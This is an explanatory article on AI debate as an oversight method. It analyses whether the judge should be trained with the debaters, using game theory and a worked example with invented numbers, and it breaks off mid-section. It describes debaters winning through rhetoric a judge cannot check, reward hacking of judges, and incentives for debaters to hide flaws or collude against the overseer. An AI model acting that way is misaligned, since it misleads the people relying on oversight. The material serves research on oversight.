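# Training the judge together with the debaters in AI debate

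## Debate training and the ways to treat its judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two language models argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or another model, and the judge decides which made the better case. In debate training, the verdict also sets the reward the two models learn from. A model trained to win the verdict is called a debater, whether it defends its own answer or one the experimenters assign. The hope is that a judge too weak to answer a question alone can still tell which of two strong opponents is right. OpenAI, where the idea originated, compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

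Most analyses of debate take the judge as given. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier work largely studied the game between two debaters before a known judge and ignored debate's role as a procedure for training models. The judge is often a trainable model too, so whoever runs the training has to decide whether to train it as well, on what data, and how often.

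### From question to update

A round of debate training starts with a question, which in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is a competition-style mathematics problem. One debater, Alice, writes a solution, and the other, Bob, writes a critique of it. A smaller model, the judge, reads the transcript of the question, solution and critique, then votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times and use the share of votes for Alice as her reward, r. Bob's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes are for Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Subtracting a half from each reward would make it a zero-sum game without changing which strategies work best.

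The last step updates the debaters' parameters by reinforcement learning. Each output the model produces receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Over many rounds, Alice moves toward solutions that the judge accepts, and Bob moves toward critiques that make the judge reject those solutions. Kenton and colleagues use self-play, in which one model plays both parts under different instructions, so each batch of training data contains rounds that train it in each role.

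Alice picks her own answer, but in other versions the experimenters assign the sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), one debater defends the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about a short story, and the other defends the most tempting wrong answer. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. After each debater gives two speeches, the judge names a winner and gives a confidence between 50 and 100 percent. Each debater's reward is the judge's final confidence in its side.

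The correct answers to the mathematics problems and the story questions are ground-truth labels, which the experimenters have independently of any verdict. Kenton and colleagues used these labels in their debate runs only for measurement, and Arnesen and colleagues likewise trained their debaters to win without rewarding them for being right. A debater therefore gets the same reward for winning with a false answer as with a true one, so all the pressure toward truth has to come through the judge.

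Researchers study what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. In the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, the consultant defends the correct answer half of the time, so a judge that always believes the consultant does no better than chance.

### The 2018 proposal and its judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. In their basic game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because the purpose of the debate is to train the model that gives it.

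Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, they hoped, both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. If a polynomial-time algorithm H replaces the human and the debaters play optimally, debates of polynomial length can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single answer without hearing an opponent reaches only NP, which computer scientists generally believe to be far smaller. Because H is fixed throughout the argument, the result concerns what good debaters can get out of a suitable judge and does not cover a judge whose standards shift as the debaters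 improve.

The judge in the proposal is a person given instructions in ordinary language, such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict the person's verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than conducting one, so the model could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Researchers could check the model by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

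They pointed to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) for a way to train that predictor. Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of short video clips. The agent acts and learns from the predicted reward while people compare pairs of clips of its behaviour and the predictor learns from all comparisons so far. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), and training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and people's actual choices. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

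The judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal is a little less fixed than it looks. Its target, the judgement of a person outside the game, stays the same. But they set no schedule for updating the predictor, and under the method they cite it would change continually.

Irving and colleagues used a judge with fixed parameters in their one machine-learning experiment. Two players, simulated by tree search, argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier already trained on labelled images with random pixels showing. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose the six. The researchers considered training the judge and players together but rejected it as "particularly bad as a test of debate", because the judge would then learn from true answers during the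 game, which debate is supposed to do without. Their objection concerns what such an experiment could prove, and they did not address whether joint training would be stable.

### Reasons to train the judge

Off-the-shelf language models have tendencies that make them a poor source of rewards. Arnesen and colleagues began with GPT-4-Turbo and found it overconfident, with the probabilities it gave clustering near the extremes. This matters more for training than for picking winners, because a debater rewarded according to the judge's confidence learns little if the judge is nearly certain every time.

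The same model also deferred to whoever was speaking. It sided with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time, before the consultant was trained to persuade. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives a figure of around 90 percent for an AI judge in earlier work. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that this deference does less harm in a debate, where the judge hears both sides, and they corrected it largely to make consultancy a tougher baseline. The deference is therefore a stronger reason to train judges for consultancy than for debate.

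A weak model may gain nothing from hearing a debate, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports. The debaters there argued for three rounds under instructions that forbade conceding and called winning the primary objective, so the judge had to work out the truth from two committed advocates. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion, and listed teaching people to judge better among the possible remedies. Lechner and colleagues prove that even a judge who errs only a few times can leave the model with a badly wrong picture of what it was supposed to learn.

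These faults are all present before training starts, but another appears only later, as the debaters change and their arguments stop resembling the judge's training data. Researchers encountered this problem early in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model imitates human preferences and a single model learns from its scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes the problem to training reward models on the initial model's outputs, which are mostly low quality, so that the scores diverge from human preferences once the outputs improve. A debate judge faces the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because the debaters search for arguments that sway it.

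### Four ways to treat the judge

The simplest option is not to train the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave instructions to a publicly available model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and never updated it, so the judge has no debate training data or loss function of its own.

Alternatively, researchers can train the judge before the debaters and then leave it unchanged. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgements of debates and consultancies from two earlier studies, then trained their debaters against this judge. A judge can also learn from model-written arguments. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned a weak supervisor on data from strong debaters, a design that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own. A judge fine-tuned beforehand counts as frozen, as does one that was never fine-tuned, because neither changes while the debaters train.

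A refreshed judge is retrained at intervals and held fixed in between. The precedents come from RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed "iterated online RLHF", a repeating cycle in which people compare outputs of the latest model, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains against the new reward model. The fresh data contained many more high-quality outputs, among which good and very good are hard to tell apart. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), that project and Meta's Llama 2 both ran the cycle about once a week. In debate, people would judge the newest transcripts, and the judge would learn from their verdicts before the debaters resumed training.

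A co-trained judge learns during the same run as the debaters, from the debates they are producing at the time. Refreshing a judge and co-training it differ in degree. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares a periodic scheme, which retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points every 400 batches, with an online scheme, which adjusts both a little as each new set of human choices arrives. Shorter periods give better results but require more retraining, which the online scheme avoids. However, the online scheme changes the reward while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by choosing learning algorithms that cope with a changing reward function.

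| Treatment | When the judge changes | What it learns from, and how | Who supplies the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Never | No debate data, no loss | Nobody |
| Fine-tuned once, then frozen | Before the debaters train | Stored transcripts; supervised loss | Earlier human judges, or a labelled dataset |
| Refreshed | At intervals | Transcripts from the latest debaters; supervised loss, one round at a time | People judging the new debates, or a labelled dataset |
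| Co-trained | Throughout the debaters' run | The debates of the current run; supervised loss, applied continually | A labelled dataset, or people giving feedback as training goes on |

The last column matters at least as much as the schedule. Suppose the judge assigns probability p to an answer after reading a transcript, and training minimises −log p. If p is the probability of the answer that a human judge chose, the model learns to imitate the human, including the human's mistakes. If p is instead the probability of the correct answer, the model learns to be accurate and can surpass the human, but only on questions that somebody has already labelled. The formula is the same in both cases, but on a debate that fooled the human judge, the two versions push the model in opposite directions.

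### The Anthropic–NYU agenda

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and New York University proposed a form of debate designed to train the judge as well as the debaters. Bowman (2023) presented it at an alignment workshop in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, with slides that credit the agenda to himself and Tamera Lanham. Two debaters argue for the two possible answers to a question, in free dialogue with the judge, and support their factual claims with evidence the judge can check. The judge gets feedback on whether its answers were correct. The debaters are trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75 percent confident in answer A, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. The judge may also decline to decide, and Bowman was content for many debates to end unresolved as long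 as the confident verdicts were right.

Training the judge and debaters simultaneously is a defining feature of the Anthropic–NYU agenda. Irving and colleagues wanted to give the judge explicit rules, such as that one exposed flaw is enough to lose. The Anthropic–NYU agenda prescribes no such rules. The norms of debate are supposed to emerge as debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which standards lead it to correct answers. For example, if debaters who dodge a rebuttal are usually defending the wrong answer, a judge with access to labels can learn to penalize dodging, which gives debaters a reason to reply.

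The early training was only loosely "simultaneous". In an experiment then under way, Anthropic was training a judge based on Claude 2 with supervised learning on the correct answers, and training debaters, also based on Claude 2, to win. Bowman described the schedule as "kind of in alternating iterations", which falls somewhere between refreshing and co-training as defined above. The judge in the finished system would be a person, who would learn from the feedback as people ordinarily do.

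The plan depends on labels, so it faces the 2018 objection that training a judge jointly with the debaters requires already knowing the truth. In reply, Bowman proposed training judges extensively in domains where people can check the answers, then using them in harder, less familiar ones. He called it a big open question whether the skill would carry over.

Later work mostly kept the judge fixed. By 2026 researchers commonly understood debate training as updating only the debaters, with any improvement of the judge as a separate addition. Kenton and colleagues follow that convention, and they describe concurrent experiments by Wells and co-authors with a similar set-up, in which reinforcement learning trains the debaters against a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues freeze the judge partly for realism, since a developer might well use last year's model to train this year's. They also expect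 debate to keep working at higher levels of capability than continual updating of the reward model would, because debate lets the judge draw on the stronger model's abilities. This remains a conjecture, because none of their runs included a debate judge that learned.

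## What changes in the game when the judge also learns

In a debate over one true and one false answer, debater H (honest) defends the true answer and debater D (dishonest) defends the false one. The names refer to the positions they defend, since both debaters train only to win. If the judge decides for H with probability p and each debater's reward is its chance of winning, H gets p and D gets 1 − p. A judge rewarded for accuracy gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so on average it also gets p.

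H and the judge therefore have the same payoff. This matters a good deal once the judge learns, but not while the judge is frozen, because a frozen judge does not respond to its payoff.

### Two debaters before a fixed judge

With a frozen judge, p depends only on the debaters. Write s for H's strategy and t for D's, let both of them randomise, and let p(s, t) be the resulting chance that H wins. If H had to announce its strategy before D chose, the most it could guarantee itself would be

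max over s of min over t of p(s, t).

If D had to announce before H chose, D could hold H down to

min over t of max over s of p(s, t).

The best payoff H can guarantee is the same whether H or D announces a strategy first, even though it never hurts to see the opponent's strategy before choosing. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games with finitely many possible moves, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call this payoff the value of the game, here v.

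It follows that all equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs and are interchangeable, meaning that if (s, t) and (s′, t′) are equilibria, then so are (s, t′) and (s′, t). *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) states both properties. Equilibria are interchangeable because s guarantees H at least v whatever D does, and t′ holds H to at most v whatever H does. Together, s and t′ give H exactly v, and neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. In debate training, it therefore does not matter which equilibrium a run finds, and H could even come from one run and D from another.

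The debaters also have nothing to gain from cooperating. Their rewards always add up to 1, so any arrangement that raises one debater's reward lowers the other's by the same amount.

In the mathematical model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), the judge is a parameter rather than a player. It helps determine the legal answers, the rules of argument and the rewards. A judge who interjects with questions becomes a "chance" player with a fixed strategy. Kovařík and Carey point out that when the debaters' rewards are exactly opposed, any shift in the judge's belief is good for one debater and bad for the other, unless both are indifferent to it. Debate needs this opposition because it gives one of the debaters a reason to attack each false claim.

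The minimax theorem guarantees that the game has a value v, but not that v is high. A game with a frozen judge that is swayed by rhetoric also has a value, perhaps a poor one, and well-trained debaters will reach it.

### The third payoff

With the judge included, the payoffs add up to p + (1 − p) + p = 1 + p, so the game is no longer constant-sum. For any fixed judge J, though, the debaters' rewards still add up to 1, so the minimax theorem still applies to them and gives a value v(J). The theorem does not determine which J a learning judge will arrive at.

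Making the total payoff constant does not restore the guarantees. Suppose we double D's reward to 2(1 − p). The three payoffs then add up to p + p + 2 − 2p = 2, so the game is constant-sum again. Nobody's incentives have changed, because D still wants p as low as possible and ranks every outcome, and every gamble over outcomes, as before. But the guarantees hold for two players who each control the whole of their side's strategy, whereas here H and the judge both want p high and each controls only part of what determines it.

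The judge cannot side with H, because it does not know which debater H is. It chooses a rule for reading transcripts and applies the rule before anyone reveals the correct answer. The labels are used only afterwards, to compute the judge's payoff.

If the judge trains on the logarithmic loss −log p instead, H and the judge still rank definite outcomes the same way, but they may rank gambles differently because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Using p as the payoff is therefore a simplification, but it doesn't change the main result of the following example. Judges that are not rewarded for accuracy at all have different incentives, which are discussed under collusion below.

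### An example with two resting points

The numbers in this example are invented. H and D each choose between presenting evidence (E) and relying on flourish (F), meaning confident, polished rhetoric. The judge chooses between checking evidence (c) and following flourish (f). Each entry is H's chance of winning.

| H's choice | D's choice | Judge checks evidence (c) | Judge follows flourish (f) |
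|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| E | F | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| F | E | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| F | F | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The numbers are based on the idea that evidence favours the truth if the judge checks it. If the judge doesn't, a debater who presents evidence loses badly to one who performs. When both debaters perform, a judge who looks for evidence finds none and has to guess, while a judge who follows the performance does slightly better.

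If the judge is fixed at c, evidence is the better choice for each debater whatever the other does. By choosing evidence over flourish, H gets 0.85 instead of 0.30 if D uses evidence, and 0.95 instead of 0.50 if D uses flourish. D, who wants the number low, gets 0.85 instead of 0.95 if H uses evidence, and 0.30 instead of 0.50 if H uses flourish. Both therefore choose evidence, and the value of the game is 0.85. If the judge is fixed at f, the same kind of comparison shows that flourish is better for both, and the value is 0.55.

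When all three players learn, (E, E, c) is a strict Nash equilibrium because each player would do strictly worse by changing its choice alone. At (E, E, c), H wins with probability p = 0.85. If only H switches to flourish, p falls to 0.30. If only D switches, p rises to 0.95. If only the judge changes and stops checking, its accuracy falls to 0.50.

But (F, F, f), where H wins with probability p = 0.55, is also a strict equilibrium. If H alone switches to evidence, p falls to 0.10, and if D alone does, p rises to 0.90. If the judge alone starts checking, it has nothing to check, and its accuracy falls from 0.55 to 0.50.

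So the game has two strict equilibria with different payoffs, which cannot happen between two debaters before a fixed judge. The equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. Six combinations mix choices from the two equilibria, and in each of them at least one player would do better by switching. For example, an H trained in the evidence equilibrium, placed with a D and a judge from the flourish equilibrium, wins only 10 percent of its debates and would do better by switching to flourish. A D from the evidence equilibrium, placed with an H and a judge from the flourish equilibrium, loses 90 percent and would also do better by switching.

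H and the judge must switch together to leave the flourish equilibrium, because each loses by switching alone. If H presents evidence and the judge starts checking at the same time, p rises to 0.95. D's best reply is then to present evidence too, which lowers p to 0.85 and puts the game in the evidence equilibrium. D cannot prevent this, but it has no reason to help, since it gets 0.45 in the flourish equilibrium and 0.15 in the evidence equilibrium.

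The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which D always uses flourish, H presents evidence one time in eighteen, and the judge checks half the time. It gives p = 0.525, slightly worse than the flourish equilibrium. Training would be unlikely to stay there, because if H presents evidence slightly more often, checking becomes worthwhile for the judge, and more checking makes evidence worthwhile for H.

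The judge in this example has perfect labels throughout. Suppose the researchers train the debaters against a judge frozen at f until both rely on flourish, and then begin rewarding the judge for accuracy. Following flourish gets 55 percent of current debates right and checking evidence gets 50 percent, so the judge keeps following flourish. Its feedback covers only the debates it actually sees, not the ones it would see if H had learned that evidence counted. A judge that could commit to checking evidence before the debaters trained would avoid this problem, and the next section discusses that remedy.

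### The judge and the honest debater as a team

If one player controlled both H and the judge, it could change the two choices together, and the flourish equilibrium would disappear. In the training game, H and the judge are separate learners with identical payoffs and a common opponent, which game theorists call an adversarial team game. The standard treatment is *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), whose set-up and results Iimura restates. Team members can talk before play but not during it, so they can agree on a strategy for each member but cannot coordinate their random choices. Once play begins, each member can deviate only on its own.

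If the members play x₁, …, xₙ, the adversary plays y and each member receives u(x₁, …, xₙ, y), the team looks for the combination of independent strategies that maximises

min over y of u(x₁, …, xₙ, y).

In a finite game, the team always has a combination of strategies that guarantees it the best payoff possible without its members correlating their choices. Any such combination forms part of a Nash equilibrium, called a team-maxmin equilibrium. Von Stengel and Koller also proved that these are exactly the equilibria with the highest payoff for the team.

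In the example, the team-maxmin equilibrium is (E, E, c). H presents evidence and the judge checks it, which guarantees the team at least 0.85, more than any other pair of independent strategies. The team could do slightly better if H and the judge shared a random signal that D could not see. They would play evidence with checking with probability 7/9 and flourish with following with probability 2/9, which guarantees 31/36, or about 0.861. If D had to announce its strategy before they chose, 31/36 would also be the lowest payoff it could hold them to. In a two-player game, the minimax theorem makes the most a player can guarantee independently equal to the least the opponent can hold it to, but here the two values are 0.85 and 0.861.

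The difference can be much larger. Lecture notes from the course *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) illustrate this with a version of matching pennies, in which two teammates and an opponent each choose heads or tails and the team scores 1 only if all three match. If the teammates toss separate fair coins, they both match the opponent a quarter of the time, whatever the opponent chooses, and they cannot guarantee more. If they share one coin, they both match the opponent half the time.

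Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, measured how much a team can lose by lacking a shared random signal and by settling in a bad equilibrium. They proved that with n players, including the adversary, and m actions each, a shared signal can multiply the team's guaranteed payoff by at most mⁿ⁻². For H and the judge against D, this factor is m, and matching pennies, where m = 2, reaches it. The loss from a bad equilibrium has no such limit. Even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of only 0 and 1, the ratio of the team's payoff in the team-maxmin equilibrium to its payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium can be infinite.

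Suppose a team scores 1 if both teammates choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second action is then also an equilibrium, even though it scores 0, because neither can raise the score by switching alone. The evidence-flourish example is milder but follows the same pattern. H and the judge lose about 0.01 because they lack a shared signal, and 0.30 if they settle in the wrong equilibrium. The main danger for a team of judge and honest debater is therefore that training settles in the wrong equilibrium.

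Could a good training algorithm find the better equilibrium? Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, survey how hard it is to compute equilibria as teams grow:

- With one player against one, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.
- With a team of two or more against a single adversary, finding one to high precision is complete for CLS, a class of problems that covers the search for points where gradient descent comes to rest. Two teammates are enough for this result.
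- With at least two players on each side, the problem is complete for PPAD, the class that captures the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium in arbitrary games. This is their own contribution, and it holds even at moderate precision.

Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for CLS-complete or PPAD-complete problems. When H and the judge play against D, the game is two against one, which is the easier of these two cases. It becomes easier still if an approximate answer is enough. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that Nash equilibria in adversarial team games have an approximation scheme whose running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

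However, the equilibrium that scheme finds could be the flourish one. Finding the team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard. Basilico and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating its value to within 3/m² is hard in three-player games with m actions per player and payoffs of 0 and 1.

These are worst-case results about arbitrary payoff tables. A table of eight entries can be solved by hand, and real debates may have more helpful structure than the games in the proofs. Nobody expects reinforcement learning on language models to reach an exact equilibrium either. But given these results, there is no general reason to expect that three learners, each improving against the others, will end up at the good equilibrium when a bad one exists. They may not settle at all. According to *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022), standard methods such as gradient descent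 can fail to stabilise at equilibria in which players randomise, even when each player has only two actions.

H and the judge can coordinate less than teammates in the theory, who can agree on a plan before play. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) adds that with enough communication, teammates could act as one player, which would reduce the game to an ordinary two-player game. In debate training, H and the judge make no plan and communicate only through a transcript that D also reads and writes. Only the researchers could choose the equilibrium for them, for instance through the judge they start from or the transcripts they first train it on.

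### Self-play

So far, H has been a separate learner that improves alongside the judge. In many experiments, however, debaters train through self-play, with the same parameters used for both H and D. The model's total reward is then always p + (1 − p) = 1, so it gains nothing overall when the judge becomes more accurate. H and the judge therefore no longer act as a team with a common interest.

During training, the debates in which the model plays H still push its parameters toward a higher p, and those in which it plays D push them toward a lower one. If the model can tell from its instructions which role it is playing, it can learn a separate policy for each, and the three-player analysis still describes the policies reasonably well. If it cannot, whatever it learns in one role carries over to the other.

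Both equilibria of the example survive even under this second possibility. Suppose the model uses evidence with the same probability x in both roles, and the judge checks with probability j. The model's gain from using evidence instead of flourish, summed over its roles as H and D, is 1.45j − 0.80. Training therefore pushes the model toward evidence if the judge checks more than about 55 percent of the time, and toward flourish if it checks less. The judge does better by checking than by following flourish once x exceeds about 0.14. A run will settle on flourish if x and j both start low, and on evidence if both start high. The shared model and the judge now have to make the joint move that H and the judge had to make before, and the model as a whole neither gains nor loses from the result.

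Self-play helps by keeping the debaters close in ability. If D were much stronger than H, p would fall for reasons unrelated to the judge's rule. But equal ability does not make the better equilibrium more likely to be selected.

### Debaters who choose their own answers

The other assumption to test is that exactly one debater is right. It holds for Arnesen and colleagues' story questions, but not for the original proposal, where debaters choose their answers freely, or for Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates.

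The mathematics debates are the easier case, since only Alice gives an answer and Bob criticises it. An accurate judge votes for Alice when her answer is correct and for Bob when it is wrong, so the judge's payoff matches Alice's in the first case and Bob's in the second. The judge therefore shares an interest with one debater on every question, but which debater varies from question to question. The judge cannot tell which one it is during the debate, and the debaters may not be able to either.

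*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines the version with freely chosen answers as a game in which each debater's loss is minus the probability that the judge accepts its answer. The judge's loss is minus the probability that the answer it accepts is true. If one answer is true and the other false, the judge's loss equals that of the debater with the true answer, as in the analysis above. If both answers are true or both are false, the debaters still compete for the verdict, but the judge's loss is the same whichever answer it picks. The judge then shares an interest with neither debater and can learn nothing from the outcome.

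How often this happens depends on which answers the debaters prefer, and Kovařík and Carey show how to work this out for a fixed judge. Because the argument that follows any pair of answers has a single value, the debaters can treat the choice of answers as a separate game with those values as payoffs. In a simple case, a question has one true and one false answer, and two debaters who give the same answer each win half the time. A debater who gives the true answer against a false one wins with probability p. If p is above one half, the true answer is better whatever the opponent says, so both debaters will give it, and if p is below one half, both will give the false answer.

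In the evidence-flourish example, both equilibria have p above one half, so debaters who could choose their answers would tell the truth in either one. The user would then get the right answer every time, even from the judge who follows flourish. By this measure, debate looks better when the debaters choose their answers than when the answers are assigned.

In the flourish equilibrium, though, the true answer has only a narrow advantage. If H's chance of winning when both debaters use flourish drops from 0.50 to 0.45 under a checking judge, and from 0.55 to 0.48 under a judge who follows flourish, both equilibria remain strict when the sides are assigned. When the debaters can choose their answers, they still tell the truth in the evidence equilibrium, but in the flourish equilibrium both give the false answer, because it wins 52 percent of the time against the true one. The judge is then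 wrong in every debate, and changing its rule would not help as long as both debaters keep giving false answers.

Sampling during training will occasionally produce a true answer, and the judge can learn from those debates. But if the debaters still rely on flourish, the judge learns that it gets 48 percent of them right by following flourish and only 45 percent by checking. Both rules do poorly, but the small difference keeps the judge following flourish. The problem of multiple equilibria therefore remains when debaters can choose their answers freely. Free choice hides a weak equilibrium while p stays above one half and turns it into complete failure once p falls below that.

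### Rewards that make debaters hold back

Changing the payoffs can also change how the debaters treat each other. Kovařík's post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* warns that well-meant changes to the rewards can break debate by giving the two sides a shared interest. Examples include penalising both debaters if the debate ends inconclusively and rewarding both if both propose good solutions.

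His example is a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percent but create a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keeps quiet if it means that both debaters lose, in which case the user never learns of the flaw.

Suppose a debater has a 50 percent chance of winning if it stays silent about the flaw. If it raises the flaw, the judge follows the argument 90 percent of the time, and in those debates the debater's chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points to 55 percent. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a point, raising the flaw gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, which is better than the 0.50 from staying silent. If confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, the expected reward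 is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, which is worse. More generally, a debater would raise the flaw under the draw rule if its initial chance of winning was below 95 percent, but under the rule that both lose, only if that chance was below 45 percent.

Kovařík and Carey describe the same danger as the incentive "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It arises when there is an outcome that both debaters want to avoid, or one that both want to reach. A varying total reward is not enough to create it. Suppose researchers gave each debater in an assigned debate a bonus of α times the judge's accuracy p, on top of its ordinary reward. H would get (1 + α)p, and D would get 1 − (1 − α)p. The total now changes with p, but for any α below 1, H still wants p high and D still wants it low. Against a fixed judge, the game remains strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game and has the same equilibria. At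 α = 1, D no longer cares who wins, and above 1 it would help H. A small bonus is harmless in this simple setting, although it weakens D's reward for attacking.

Kovařík's argument therefore does not apply directly when the only new payoff is the judge's own, because the debaters do not receive it. Their rewards still add up to 1 against the judge they face at any moment, so neither can gain by going easy on the other. Bowman's proposal to let the judge decline to decide also keeps the total at 1, provided that an undecided debate counts as a draw.

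The same argument can apply to the judge, however. If H has the awkward flaw to report and a confused judge earns nothing, the judge's expected payoff is again 0.495 when H reports the flaw, compared with 0.50 when H doesn't mention it. Accuracy training would then give the judge a slight reason to ignore objections that are hard to explain. Once it ignores them, H has no reason to raise them, even though the debaters' rewards are still strictly opposed. Giving the judge half credit for an undecided debate would raise its payoff to 0.545 and remove this incentive. The researchers therefore have to choose a reward for undecided debates for the judge as well as for the debaters.

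Strictly opposed rewards may not produce strictly opposed debaters. A commenter on Kovařík's post objected that two trained systems might learn different proxies for winning, then cooperate to bring about a situation that each counts as a victory. Different beliefs can have the same effect. In Kovařík's example, if one person thinks an object is chocolate and their enemy thinks it is poison, both will be happy for the first to eat it. Kovařík accepted that this can happen but replied that he had assumed the debaters were copies of each other, which would eliminate most such cases. Self-play comes close to meeting that assumption, but it has no separate honest learner to share the judge's interest in accuracy.

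## Which learner moves first, and how fast each is updated

The flourish equilibrium survives because H and the judge would have to change together to leave it. If the judge fixed its rule before the debaters trained, they would adapt to it and no joint change would be needed. Game theorists distinguish three orders of play:

- In simultaneous play, each player chooses a strategy without seeing the others' choices. The resting points are Nash equilibria.
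- In judge-first play, the judge commits to a rule and the debaters respond. The judge picks the rule with their response in mind.
- In debaters-first play, the debaters commit and the judge responds with the best rule against them. The debaters take that response into account.

The outcome of either sequential order is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The player who commits is the leader, and those who respond are followers.

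Freezing the judge makes it the leader, since the debaters then train against a fixed rule until they respond to it as well as they can. Fully retraining the judge after every debater update makes it the follower. Alternating between a few judge updates and a few debater updates falls between these two.

The update schedule determines only which learner adapts to the other. A Stackelberg leader also anticipates how the follower will adapt, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't train a debater to do this, because each reward comes from the current judge. When the judge leads, researchers can account for the debaters' adaptation by training debaters against each of several frozen judges and keeping the best judge.

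### A judge that commits

In the evidence-flourish example, a judge gets 0.85 if it commits to checking evidence and 0.55 if it commits to following flourish. A judge that moves first therefore commits to checking evidence, and the flourish equilibrium disappears.

The judge could also commit to checking only some of the time. If it checks with probability j, the debaters' best responses give it the following accuracy:

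- 0.55 − 0.05j for j up to 0.5, where both debaters use flourish
- 0.10 + 0.85j for j between 0.5 and 0.8, where H presents evidence and D uses flourish
- 0.50 + 0.35j for j above 0.8, where both present evidence

Accuracy is 0.55 at j = 0, falls to 0.525 at j = 0.5, and returns to 0.55 only when the judge checks about 53 percent of the time. A judge that starts at j = 0 and tries small increases will therefore return to 0, even if the debaters adapt fully before it measures each result. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish local Stackelberg equilibria, which are best only within a limited region of strategies, from global ones. Here j = 0 is a local equilibrium and j = 1 is the global one, so moving first helps the judge only if it can jump to a value of j far from its current one.

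Commitment also helps only as much as the chosen rule allows. Lechner and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which both debaters know a fixed judge whose rule verifies the truth. If each debater optimises against the other, the one proposing answers always proposes the true answer and supports it with irrefutable arguments. Real judges fall short of this, and the frozen judge that Kenton and colleagues used gave verdicts that tracked correctness less well as training went on. A committed judge's accuracy on early debates can mislead, because the debaters have not yet adapted. In the example, the judge's accuracy is 0.95 until D learns to present evidence, then 0.85.

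### A judge that follows

Now suppose the researchers fully retrain the judge after every change in the debaters' strategies, and the debaters anticipate this. The judge's best rule depends only on H. It should check if H presents evidence and follow flourish if H does not. H's chance of winning is then:

| | D presents evidence | D uses flourish |
|---|---|---|
| H presents evidence | 0.85 | 0.95 |
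| H uses flourish | 0.90 | 0.55 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. If both debaters present evidence, H gains by switching to flourish, because the retrained judge will follow it and p rises from 0.85 to 0.90. D then switches to flourish too, which lowers p to 0.55. H returns to evidence, the judge goes back to checking, and p rises to 0.95. D then returns to evidence, p falls to 0.85, and the cycle starts again.

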